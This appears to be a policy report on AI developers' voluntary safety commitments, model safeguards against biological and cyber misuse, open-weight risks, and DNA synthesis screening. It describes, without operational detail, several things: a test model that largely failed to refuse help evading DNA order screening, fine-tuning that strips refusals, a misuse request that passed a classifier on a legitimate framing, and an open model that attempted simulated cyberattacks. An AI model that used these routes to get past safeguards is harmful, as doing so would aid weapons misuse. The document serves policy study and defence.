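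The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Each signatory agreed to decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable and to publish a framework for managing risks. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). According to that paper, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework by November 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. None of the companies it lists, with or without a framework, is a drug-discovery firm, so these promises do not cover a case like MegaSyn.

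Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing text on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. None came close to defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk the company would accept.

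These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, and they acknowledge that AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop good practice. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had also helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. More importantly, the researchers graded the companies' texts rather than their conduct. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

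The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, before the White House accord of September 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leaders' numerical scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where a B is worth 3. Grades for safety frameworks alone ran from B- to F, according to the institute's summary.

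The grades depend on the judgement of seven people who chose their own weights, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its finding about pausing is easier to check because the companies publish their pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement.

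### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was updated in April 2025 to let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

Other companies have taken similar positions. In a 2025 revision, Google DeepMind allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it would add little risk to what competitors had already released. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it might not apply if a rival's model is equally dangerous. Stelling and colleagues point out that under such standards, a company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline against which the others measure theirs.

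In the earlier example, each of ten independent developers had a 5% chance of releasing something dangerous. If one of them promises to hold back only as long as the other nine do, its promise has about a 37% chance of lapsing. The condition makes some sense, because a second dangerous release usually adds less harm than the first. But the second model may be cheaper, easier to use or better at the task, and a company that wants to sell it is poorly placed to judge how much harm that adds.

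Even without competition, a safety framework may not bind the developer that wrote it. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified each passage of OpenAI's framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages or allows an action. They found requests to test for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but no demands. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it.

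The first part of this argument does not distinguish OpenAI from a more careful company, because no voluntary document can force its author to act. The chief executive's power to overrule the advisers is a more specific weakness, and a company could remove it. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the board can reverse a decision, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company 90% for that arrangement. Whether it would work depends on how willing the directors are to overrule the chief executive.

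Companies have also weakened their frameworks by changing a few words. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at roughly double the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, then removed the figure. It also stopped naming the internal councils that would review decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Some may be harmless, but without an explanation outsiders cannot tell whether a company was correcting its framework or backing away from a commitment.

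### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and its promise to pause was the best known in the industry. The promise always had an exception, which the company widened before dropping the promise.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing | Exception or freedom it kept |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe |
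| October 2024 to May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 onwards | To delay highly capable models if it is clearly ahead, or if its close rivals all have strong safeguards and it does not yet match them | It may also pause in other situations, but does not promise to |

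Anthropic's original policy said that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Many people took this as a firm commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. He also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy said that Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

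Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting its policy. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others that a pause was necessary, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Its main argument was about competition. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out recommendations for the whole industry, then adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that promising to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering to Them*).

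The two remaining promises to delay do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. This is the hardest case, and a likely one, because the leading models are often only weeks or months apart. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams. Neither promise would apply to a model that could help design a chemical weapon but could not automate or speed up research to that degree.

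Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do, and it has not lowered the safeguards it already had. But it had previously expected to need a higher standard, which it never defined, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It now plans to extend the existing protections to more kinds of requests instead. Security against thieves with a state's resources is now a recommendation to the industry.

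Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard at what it called reasonable cost, then rewrote the policy containing its pledge to pause before its models reached the levels where it expected compliance to become much harder. It therefore never had to choose between keeping the pledge and falling behind. For the public, the result is similar to a broken pledge, because a promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it when it expects the promise to become hard to keep.

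Smaller revisions followed the same pattern. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the short interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, when ASL-3 came into force, the company narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that dangerous use by large numbers of customers was a greater threat than theft by a few employees. Both explanations are plausible, but each change made the policy easier to follow.

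The company has shown restraint that it never promised. In April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, it announced that it was holding back Claude Mythos over concerns about cyberattacks, although its new policy has no threshold for them. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model. Customers, rivals and governments cannot plan around such restraint because they do not know when it will begin or end.

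### The case for weaker promises

Anthropic defends the change with the familiar argument that stopping alone may only give the lead to less careful developers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept this argument. They were worried about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have either fallen behind or used the exception. Using the exception would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they did. Williams and Freund thought it better to drop the pledge openly and publish more about the risks. Anthropic now does this in regular reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally.

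Admitting that a promise is weak is better than pretending it is strong. But Williams and Freund also note that the public loses the warning that a pause would have given. A report that admits to high risk while the company carries on will attract much less attention than a pause. They add that if competition prevents any developer from acting alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Sofi also concludes that regulation is needed, and wants developers to be required to submit their weapons-risk tests to an outside body with real authority.

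Another advantage of flexible texts is that companies can change them as they learn. Early frameworks had to set thresholds for models that did not exist, using tests that nobody had tried. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that rigid rules written too early can do harm, and that voluntary practice is a good way to find out which rules work. This argument supports changes to how a company tests or protects a model more than it supports a clause about rivals, because a competitor's release does not make the company's own model any safer.

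Promises can also outlast companies' willingness to keep them if lawmakers copy them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union have since written requirements for such frameworks into law or official codes. The commentator Zvi credits Anthropic's policy with this influence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, despite thinking that the company has largely given up on hard commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Such a penalty makes a promise more believable but also gives a company a reason to promise less.

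Wildeford describes a second way that voluntary safety practices can gain legal force. When deciding whether a company was negligent, courts often look at what similar companies usually do, so a common safety practice can become the standard that other companies have to meet. But if all the leading developers weaken a practice together, a victim would find it harder to argue that reasonable care required it. Wildeford doubts there is enough time for AI to follow aviation's slow path from voluntary practice to regulation, and expects that binding rules will be necessary.

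### Which promises can outsiders verify?

Concern for its reputation can lead a company to keep a promise only if somebody can tell when the company has broken it. Developers' promises differ widely in how easily anyone can detect a breach.

| Promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework, test results or a record of changes | Whether the document exists and how it differs from the last one |
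| Reward people who report flaws | Whether the scheme exists and what it covers |
| Refuse dangerous requests | Some of it, by trying to get past the safeguards |
| Protect model weights from theft | Very little, unless an auditor has access or a theft becomes public |
| Add safeguards above a capability threshold | Whether the company announced them, but seldom whether it should have done so earlier |
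| Pause if the risk is too high | When a model comes out, but not what the company knew beforehand |

The easiest promises to check mostly concern documents. A company can publish every report on time and still set its thresholds too high or overlook a security weakness. The promises that matter most for misuse of chemistry or biology depend on test results and internal decisions, which outsiders usually see only in the form the company chooses. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and rated voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest in institutional design. This is one researcher's judgement, but it is consistent with the difficulty of checking such commitments.

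Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. This would have settled many of the doubtful cases in their study. Public reporting would work less well for security commitments, because the details might help thieves, so somebody would have to inspect the company in private.

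Anthropic allows more outside review than most developers. It commissions a review about once a year, which checks whether it followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were safe. Outside experts must also examine the full risk report for a highly capable model if the company has heavily redacted the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board of directors, can also request such a review. The experts may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. Stelling and colleagues examined the twelve frameworks and found that no company had promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

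Employees can see more than any of these reviewers. Anthropic promises them an anonymous way to report violations, protection from retaliation and the freedom to raise safety concerns publicly. It used to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the material is too sensitive to circulate widely.

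Promises that depend on rivals are the hardest to verify, because an outsider would need to know what several companies are building and how well each protects it. Even the company that makes the promise may not know this. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for a delay apply, and will then have to use its best judgement.

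## Do the restrictions that developers build into their models hold once others use them?

Developers can build some of their promises into their models. A company that says its chatbot will not help with weapons can train the model to refuse such requests, and the refusal then applies in millions of conversations that no employee reads. Outsiders can test a refusal, which they can't do with a promise to pause. But some users will try to get around the limits or switch to a model with fewer.

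### Five ways to restrict a model

Developers can first restrict a model before training, by leaving dangerous material out of the data. The model may then not acquire that knowledge. This works only if the developer can tell which material matters, and if the model can't infer what is missing from the rest of the data. It also withholds the knowledge from every user, including someone designing a vaccine who needs a model trained on the viruses that infect people.

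Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding it for declining them and for answering harmless ones. The model then has to recognise danger from what the user writes, which is hard because a toxicologist may ask the same question as a poisoner.

A classifier is a separate program that checks requests, answers or both, and blocks those that look too dangerous. Developers can adjust it without retraining the main model and can make it as strict as they like. But a strict classifier blocks many legitimate requests, because nearly everyone who asks about biology is harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million biology requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones.

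Trusted access reduces that drawback by relaxing the limits for users the developer has vetted. It depends on finding out who people are and what they intend, and it tends to exclude capable researchers who don't work for a well-known employer.

Finally, a company can monitor an account over weeks or months, because a series of ordinary requests may add up to a worrying project. Monitoring blocks little research directly, but it exposes confidential work to the company. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classifies 20 controls that operate while people use a model, and notes that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring how companies train their models.

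| Restriction | What it depends on | Legitimate work it can block | What remains once anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving data out | Knowing which data matter | Research on the same organisms, chemicals or software flaws | The gap, until someone trains the model further |
| Training to refuse | Recognising danger in a request | Questions that resemble an attacker's | The refusals, until someone removes them |
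| Classifier | Control over the computers that run the model | Ordinary science close to the forbidden area | Nothing, unless the new operator adds one |
| Trusted access | Reliable checks on identity and purpose | Work by people without recognised credentials | Nothing |
| Account monitoring | Records, and staff to investigate them | Little directly, though it costs privacy | Nothing, unless a hosting company does it |

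Developers have made these limits broader as their models have improved. The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic switched on in 2025 focused narrowly on certain tasks in weapons development. The company says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* that it had kept the rules lighter on its older models because they could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology. By 2026 Fable was passing "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to the older Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Those requests must include many from people doing ordinary medical research, who lose some of the help that a better model could have given them.

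### Why one layer is not enough

Meta claimed that Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026, refused 98% of requests about biological weapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). At that rate, one dangerous request in 50 still gets an answer. Adding a classifier that misses 5% of dangerous requests would cut this to one in 1,000, provided the two fail independently. If every request that gets past the model also gets past the classifier, the rate stays at one in 50. Developers therefore need safeguards that fail in different ways, and need to test each one with the others switched off.

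Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, OpenAI let SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, test several versions of the model with different safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes one version with the biology classifiers switched off, another with neither classifiers nor trained refusals for biology, and others with the full safeguards that customers would get. SecureBio received access on October 26 and chose its own methods.

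One test measures whether a model will help someone get past the checks that synthetic DNA makers run on orders. With no biological safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, so refusals matter. The early version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers.

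The versions with full safeguards had refused everything throughout, so ordinary customers would probably have been protected even if nobody had found the weakness. The weakness still mattered because some users may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may switch the classifiers off for people it trusts. In both cases the next safeguard is the model's own refusals, and this version had almost none.

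This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a safeguard, in this case in less than three weeks. It is also a warning, because a protection that worked in one model had largely disappeared from its successor. A company that tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect score and missed the weak layer. Because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, the model's later 100% score on that test is weaker evidence of how it would handle other kinds of dangerous requests.

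It is easier to count refusals than to measure the harm they prevent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for experts, but a high score does not prove that a model could help somebody make a virus. Jasper Götting, who leads AI research at SecureBio, told The Irish Times that finding out would usually require slow and costly laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND added that some of those experiments would be unsafe, because nobody can responsibly test the whole path to a biological weapon. Developers therefore have to decide how many scientists their models' refusals should inconvenience without knowing how much danger those refusals prevent.

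A model can also fail by refusing harmless questions. *BioTIER* (2026), another test that SecureBio used, checks both whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and whether it answers harmless ones. Meta's 98% measures only the refusal of hazardous questions, so a model that refused every question about biology would score 100%.

### What Anthropic saw in its accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that worried the company. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such use is.

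Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes two cases. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found links to a military research institute. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers kept the researcher from using the company's more capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had given only limited help.

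The third project, a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, got past the classifier because its stated purpose was legitimate science. Claude Opus 5 wrote the whole application in about an hour. The account belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen customers and hid their identities, so even careful monitoring would have shown several people's work mixed together.

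The last two cases involved toxins, and one closely resembles the MegaSyn experiment. A researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of molecules from venom and then a program to improve them. The aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the work covered targets linked to paralysis as well as therapeutic ones, and the same program could have served either purpose. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, a rule that is much easier to apply than a judgement about what someone intends to do with a toxin.

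Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries, and found about 35 research efforts of possible concern, most of them civilian science. Scripps News reports that the company could not be certain whether the people involved "intended harm", and that those in the five case studies were working scientists. Anthropic blocked suspicious work without waiting for certainty. That may be sensible when a mistake could start an epidemic, but it may also have cut off people working on vaccines. The company withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the techniques, so outside scientists can't judge how often it was right.

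Still, few other bodies could have carried out such a review. A university ethics committee sees submitted proposals and a funder sees applications, but Anthropic could see scientists drafting an application and compare what they told the funder with what they told Claude. In the fifth case, progress reports that the researcher wrote with Claude's help kept the identity of the biological agents vague, which the company took as a sign of concealment.

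Anthropic's ability to respond was more limited. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the chikungunya request, but the operator came back under new identities. When Claude rejected a request, the same platform sent it to other companies' models with looser limits. A refusal by one developer delayed these users and perhaps reduced the quality of what they got, but they could then try the next developer's model. This is again the problem of several independent actors, except that here software sent the requests automatically.

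None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. This may be because the stricter safeguards on those models worked, but Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the period ended, and a company can report only the misuse it detects.

### Can vetting tell a safe user from a dangerous one?

Anthropic concluded that it needed both strong filters and a way to verify researchers and their work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run trusted access programmes. Amodei has said that such programmes could build on drug companies' existing procedures for handling dangerous biological material. AI companies would then not have to invent their own system, and they could check a drug company's staff, premises and reputation.

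Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants to go further and limit tools this capable to trusted researchers, so that scientists in Russia, China and North Korea cannot use them for prohibited weapons programmes (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026).

Vetting should work best against an individual with no scientific background, who would struggle to produce a credible employer and project. It is weaker against the users in Anthropic's cases, who were real scientists, some of them at state institutions. A government that wants access can also supply genuine credentials. Vetting would not have stopped the MegaSyn run either, because almost any programme would have admitted Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and its scientists had no harmful intent to detect. Developers therefore still have a reason to monitor users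 they have approved.

### What leaving data out achieves

Classifiers, vetting and monitoring all require the developer to run the model on computers it controls, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to build any restrictions into the model itself. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and measured the result.

During training, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared that version with one trained with the security material and tasks included, using an internal test in which a model has to build a working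 attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The figures for the rival and the predecessor come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the cuts, the new model would have scored about 57 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The released model fails twice as many tasks as the uncut one, 19% against 9.5%, but this may matter little to an attacker who can choose among many targets.

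Moonshot made a real sacrifice by limiting its model's hacking ability, and it published a comparison that developers rarely provide. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes its modest aim as "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts met that standard, since the model stayed behind closed models that had been on the market for at least three months. They also kept it from beating DeepSeek's open model on this test. But the standard depends on what others have released, like the clauses about rivals in some safety frameworks. It allows each new open model to be more dangerous than the last, as long as a closed model is already as capable.

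The most likely reason for the small effect is that attacking software requires much the same skill as writing and repairing it. Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking. A company that wants a model to program very well can remove the training material on attacks and still leave most of the hacking ability in place.

Knowledge of a particular virus or poison may be hard to remove from a model, even though it consists of specific facts. An early sign of this was the MegaSyn experiment, in which the program generated known chemical warfare agents that were not in its training data.

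Developers of biology models have deliberately left some data out of training. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a model that predicts and writes DNA sequences. The developers of ESM3, a similar model for proteins, removed sequences that they considered a biosafety risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for such models, reports that in systematic tests ESM3 still reconstructed known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts.

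Excluding data still has some value despite that result. A model that reconstructs a known protein adds little to the published literature, and an attacker would still have to make the protein. A model may also be less reliable on topics missing from its training data, which would slow an attacker down. But a developer cannot assume that a model lacks an ability just because the relevant data were excluded, so it has to test for the ability afterwards, as Moonshot did.

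Excluding data from Evo 2's training has a further weakness, because the model's weights are public and others can train it on any data they choose. Exclusion also most hinders researchers who study the missing organisms. A group tracking how a human virus evolves would benefit from a good model of viral DNA, and may have to train Evo 2 on the excluded data itself.

### Most biology tools have no safeguard

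Evo 2 and ESM3 are exceptions because their developers added safeguards. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey (about 11) had any, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments. The survey of more than 1,100 models found an even lower share. Many of the tools without safeguards presumably don't need them, since predicting how a plant enzyme folds, for example, is harmless.

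Another study in the same report rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the top tools was therefore both rated high-risk and freely available. Some developers are more careful. Google DeepMind, for example, gives only selected researchers access to its protein-design tool, AlphaProteo.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pointed out that safeguards that work for chatbots often do not carry over to biological AI tools. A chatbot can look for signs of the user's purpose in the wording of a request, but a protein model may receive only a string of letters that stand for amino acids. These models also tend to need less computing power than chatbots, so university groups can build and run them, and a small academic team is unlikely to have staff who vet users or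 monitor accounts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that developers often release such tools openly by default, without deliberately assessing the risk.

General-purpose models are making biological tools easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an industry body that several large AI companies set up, warns that combining the two may produce capabilities that neither shows when tested separately. A chatbot that operates a protein model for its user can refuse a request, and that may be the only refusal in the process. Someone who knows how to use the protein model without the chatbot avoids that check.

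Keeping a specialised model private may not work for long if its developers publish a full description of it. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biological safeguards off, to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers about them. The model's copies reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published results, so some performed better than the originals. This would make a general model's refusals more important, because they also help prevent people from rebuilding tools that other developers have withheld.

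### When anyone can download the model

A company that runs its own model can repair a weak safeguard for every user at once, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Once a company has published the weights, it can only release a better version and hope that people switch. The old copies keep working, and the company cannot see who has them.

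Later users can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, is one of the main attractions of open weights because it lets a hospital or a small company adapt a model to its own work. It can also remove safeguards, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that fine-tuned open models have given out hazardous information about pandemic agents. Some people now share versions of open models with the refusals already removed. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested these and found almost no guardrails, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point.

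Users can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes had this effect, and standard tests often missed it. Legal terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

Some open models can be misused with little or no alteration. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks when the British and American government institutes that test AI examined it in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

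That comparison understates how useful the open model is to an attacker, because the institutes tested the American models with their main safeguards switched off, while customers get them with the safeguards on. An attacker may do better with a weaker model that usually helps than with a stronger one that usually refuses. The lag of four to seven months between open and closed models measures only their ability, not how often they refuse. The Decoder quotes the British institute's warning that open models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

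There are still good arguments for publishing weights. Moonshot says that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. Researchers can study an open model in ways a closed one does not allow, and people with confidential data can use it without sending anything to a company that monitors them. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers decide case by case and open a model only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable. This is reasonable advice for a careful developer, but, as they acknowledge, one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open, and no common standard exists to settle the disagreement.

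Ansari's study covers 20 controls. The technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, so a lack of technology is not the main obstacle. But the controls hold only if the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and differed slightly on the other two.

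Some controls can survive fine-tuning because they sit outside the model. Most people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3 will rent access from a hosting company, which could run its own classifier and monitor its customers' accounts, but only if it chose to or a law required it. Many biology models are small enough that a laboratory can run them on its own computers, as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did with MegaSyn, so there is no hosting company to apply these controls.

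## What happened when other fields with dangerous products policed themselves?

A laboratory can design a genetic sequence on its own computer without anyone checking, but it usually has to order the DNA from a supplier. The supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the design came from a careful company's AI model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Many suppliers check both orders and customers, a practice called synthesis screening, and for about twenty years they have done so largely by choice. Chemical manufacturers and biologists have also tried to police themselves, and researchers have had longer to study the results.

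### How DNA suppliers check an order

In 2002, scientists in New York State built a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from a live virus. Four years later, a *Guardian* reporter used a made-up company to order a short piece of the smallpox genome, designed to be as harmless as possible, for delivery to a house in London. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) suggest in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that suppliers probably took the story as a warning that a real misuse of ordered DNA would harm the whole industry.

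A 2004 US law against making the smallpox virus also worried suppliers, because it defined the virus so broadly that filling an ordinary order might be a serious crime. In 2006 seven companies formed a consortium, partly to lobby for better rules, and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five companies founded its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), in November 2009.

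IGSC members follow a common protocol. Software compares each order with the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public database. It also compares the proteins the DNA would produce. If something matches, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, accept it after looking further into the customer, or reject it.

The company also checks customers. Each customer gives a name, institution, address and contact details, and the company checks the name against government lists. Anyone ordering a sequence from a regulated pathogen must also explain its intended use, and the company independently verifies that person. Members promise to supply such sequences only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, and they keep records of the screening for eight years.

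Companies almost settled for a weaker standard. In 2009 a group of German firms was finishing a code of conduct that relied on human experts. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic check against a list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date, with no human review. The automatic check would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and *Nature* described the dispute as a "standards war". Critics pointed out that many firms already did better, and the two manufacturers withdrew the plan within months. Both then helped found the IGSC, whose protocol requires human review.

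In this case, price competition lowered the standard and disapproval from other companies raised it again. The US government's first guidance, in 2010, was voluntary, and some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than companies were already meeting. Five years later, a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that compliance was widespread. By policing itself, the young industry had built a workable system before any government had one.

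### What screening costs, and why companies want a law

When DNA manufacturers screen orders, software can compare the sequences cheaply, but the experts who examine the matches are expensive. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of those experts, so screening makes up a growing share of the cost of filling each order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that screening also delays some orders and occasionally forces companies to turn away revenue. Manufacturers that screen may therefore lose orders to competitors that don't.

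Most suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids may not screen their orders. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that outsiders can identify screening at only 69 of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. This figure counts companies, not orders, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. The largest suppliers generally do screen, including major Chinese ones such as BGI. Suppliers in many poorer countries have never had a rule to follow, and Zakaria and colleagues found that this often explains the lack of screening there better than opposition does.

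Suppliers can miss suspicious orders even when they screen. In tests published in 2024, nearly all the suppliers approached, including most of those in the IGSC, filled orders that should have raised concern. The consortium replied that the study was misleading and that its members had screened correctly.

A buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier willing to fill the order, and the same problem weakens restraint among AI developers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds projects to prevent biological disasters, set a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% screened and buyers could not tell which, a buyer would have a 20% chance of finding a supplier that didn't screen on the first try, and about a 49% chance after trying three at random.

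Those odds assume that nothing happens after a refusal. If the first supplier to notice a suspicious order reports it, the buyer may not get a second attempt. Reporting is therefore more useful than refusal alone, but it is uncomfortable for a company that holds its customers' confidential designs and depends on their trust. An AI developer faces the same difficulty when it bans a suspicious account but leaves the user free to open one elsewhere.

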